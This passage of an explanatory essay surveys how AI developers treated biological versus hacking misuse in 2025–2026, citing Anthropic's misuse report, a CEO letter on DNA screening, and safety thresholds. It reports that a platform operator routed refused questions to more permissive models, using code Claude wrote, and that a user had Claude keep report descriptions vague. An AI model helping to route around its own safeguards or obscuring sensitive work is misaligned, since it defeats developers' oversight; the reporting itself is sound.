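The order is odd, because these companies had tried to secure biology first. It makes more sense if "securing" a field means keeping the most capable models away from the general public. The filters of 2025 let anyone use the model and blocked a narrow set of answers, but they did little about trained scientists whose questions looked like ordinary research. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told the newspaper that the information needed to make a weapon may also be needed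 to make a vaccine.

In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times report from the same month, Volz wrote that biological misuse had drawn less attention as an existential risk than catastrophic cyberattacks or AI agents that do not follow human intentions. He thought one reason was that past examples had mostly come from research settings. Yet he also counted biological weapons among experts' most serious concerns about AI, which matches what AI leaders had privately told Axios. A danger can worry people most without getting the most coverage, especially when hacking produces real victims every week.

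### Five cases from Anthropic's misuse report

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first cases of suspicious biological work by its own users. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* calls the 154-page document the industry's first known admission of this kind. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven sorts of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes five biological cases without naming the people, institutions or countries:

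- A grant application proposed gain-of-function research on a mosquito-borne virus. The application suggested that civilians were doing the research, but a military institute was to host it. The request came through a platform that hid its users' location from Anthropic.
- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude.
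- A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on viruses of the smallpox family in about an hour.
- A researcher in a state-supported programme built a catalogue of animal venoms, along with software to design new molecules from them. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines.
- A researcher redesigned toxins by computer for a national programme, and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports deliberately vague.

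None of these people told Claude that they wanted to make a weapon. Anthropic describes them as working scientists and does not assert that any of them intended harm. It banned their accounts, but in most cases the clearest violation was that they had disguised their location to use Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. In the venom and toxin cases, this is the only reason Anthropic gives for the bans. The evidence of a possible weapons programme is the subject of the research, the institutions involved and the effort to hide something, but people may hide their location simply to use a good chatbot.

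The filters worked as designed, but that was not always enough. They blocked every request in the case of the mosquito-borne virus and confined the bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. The other three proceeded largely unhindered because the filters were built to detect known weapons that a novice might make. Anthropic concluded that it cannot reliably judge an expert's intentions with a filter, and that it should offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

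Bans were no more reliable. The operator of the platform in the first case returned within days and changed its software so that questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other companies. Claude wrote much of that code, which the operator had described as a fix for excessive refusals. The research continued, and Claude helped edit the results. One developer's safeguards therefore have limited value if a user can take the same question elsewhere.

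The outside reviewers were more alarmed than Anthropic. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense who read the document before publication, told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, saw in it real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens. Both went further than the published facts support. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company did not know whether anyone in the first case meant to turn the research into a weapon.

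Some of the press went further still, with the *Washington Examiner* reporting that researchers had used Claude "to develop biological weapons". Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* more accurately described research that could aid their development. Anthropic cautioned that the cases do not show an imminent biological threat. It searched a month of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

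The hacking cases in the same document are far more conclusive. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 identity records from one North African agency. In another case, criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company and demanded a ransom. The evidence is firmer even for conventional weapons than for biology, which would rank low by proven misuse. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

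The cases also fall outside most of the developers' biological thresholds, which concern beginners. These users had training, laboratories and sometimes government backing. This fits the virologists' earlier warnings about experienced users. It may also partly reflect how Anthropic looks for misuse, since a research programme that exchanges thousands of messages with a model leaves more evidence than an amateur who asks a few questions and gives up.

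### Rival companies and the DNA letter

The heads of the leading AI companies published their letter to Congress about DNA screening on 4 June 2026, two days after President Trump signed the order that covered only hacking. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang of Meta. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in *Fortune* that they had put aside fierce competition to warn of a threat their own technology had helped create.

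The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) contains the full text of the letter, which the think tank organised with the Institute for Progress. The signatories wanted DNA sellers and the makers of machines that produce DNA to check orders and customers. They also wanted sellers to keep records so that investigators could trace a threat to its source, even if it came from several orders that each looked harmless.

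The letter describes the evidence on present-day threats from AI as "genuinely mixed", though it adds that models are improving quickly. It also says that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI.

When the letter came out, 69 leaders in AI and national security had signed it, according to NSCEB (2026), a US government commission on biotechnology. They included Kevin Esvelt, who had wanted such checks since before ChatGPT, and Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. This many people could agree because the measure is fairly cheap and is useful even if chatbots add nothing to the danger. For the same reason, their signatures are weak evidence that they all consider biology the worst misuse of AI.

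Executives of DNA companies such as Twist Bioscience signed too, which slightly weakens the suspicion that AI companies merely wanted to pass the burden to another industry. But the larger sellers already check their orders voluntarily, so a law would mostly add costs for their less careful competitors. On the same day, OpenAI announced a programme giving vetted biodefence researchers access to its models, and mattsbiodefense called the timing a coordinated public relations moment but still supported the law.

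### Naming, testing, thresholds and safeguards

Biology no longer clearly comes first in developers' public statements. Anthropic's misuse report starts with hacking and covers biology fifth of seven subjects, though it calls biological misuse one of the most serious risks of frontier models. The company's July 2026 policy still opens with chemical and biological weapons. Developers seem to name biology first when discussing the worst that could happen, but start with hacking when they describe what is happening now.

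In 2025, biology clearly received more testing than hacking. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent lists seven kinds of biological test and two kinds of hacking test. By April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* reported targeted red teaming for both. Biological tests probably still take more work from outside specialists, partly because they are harder to do well. Even with the extra work, their results are less clear than those of hacking tests.

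Biology has kept its lead best in the written thresholds, at least at Anthropic, where chemical and biological weapons are the only kinds of misuse with their own thresholds. OpenAI has thresholds for both biology and hacking, and its risk assessments have gone higher for hacking. The company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack, one level above the rating that triggered its biological safeguards in 2025.

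Safeguards against biological misuse came about a year before those against hacking. Anthropic had filtered biological requests since Opus 4, but Opus 4.6, its most capable model before Mythos Preview, still had no filters that blocked hacking requests. Hacking then led to a stricter measure, withholding a model altogether. The restrictions on hacking were based on evidence that Mythos Preview had found and exploited real flaws in widely used software. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, from August 2026, Steph Guerra of RAND said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" in biology, so the biological restrictions were still mainly a precaution.
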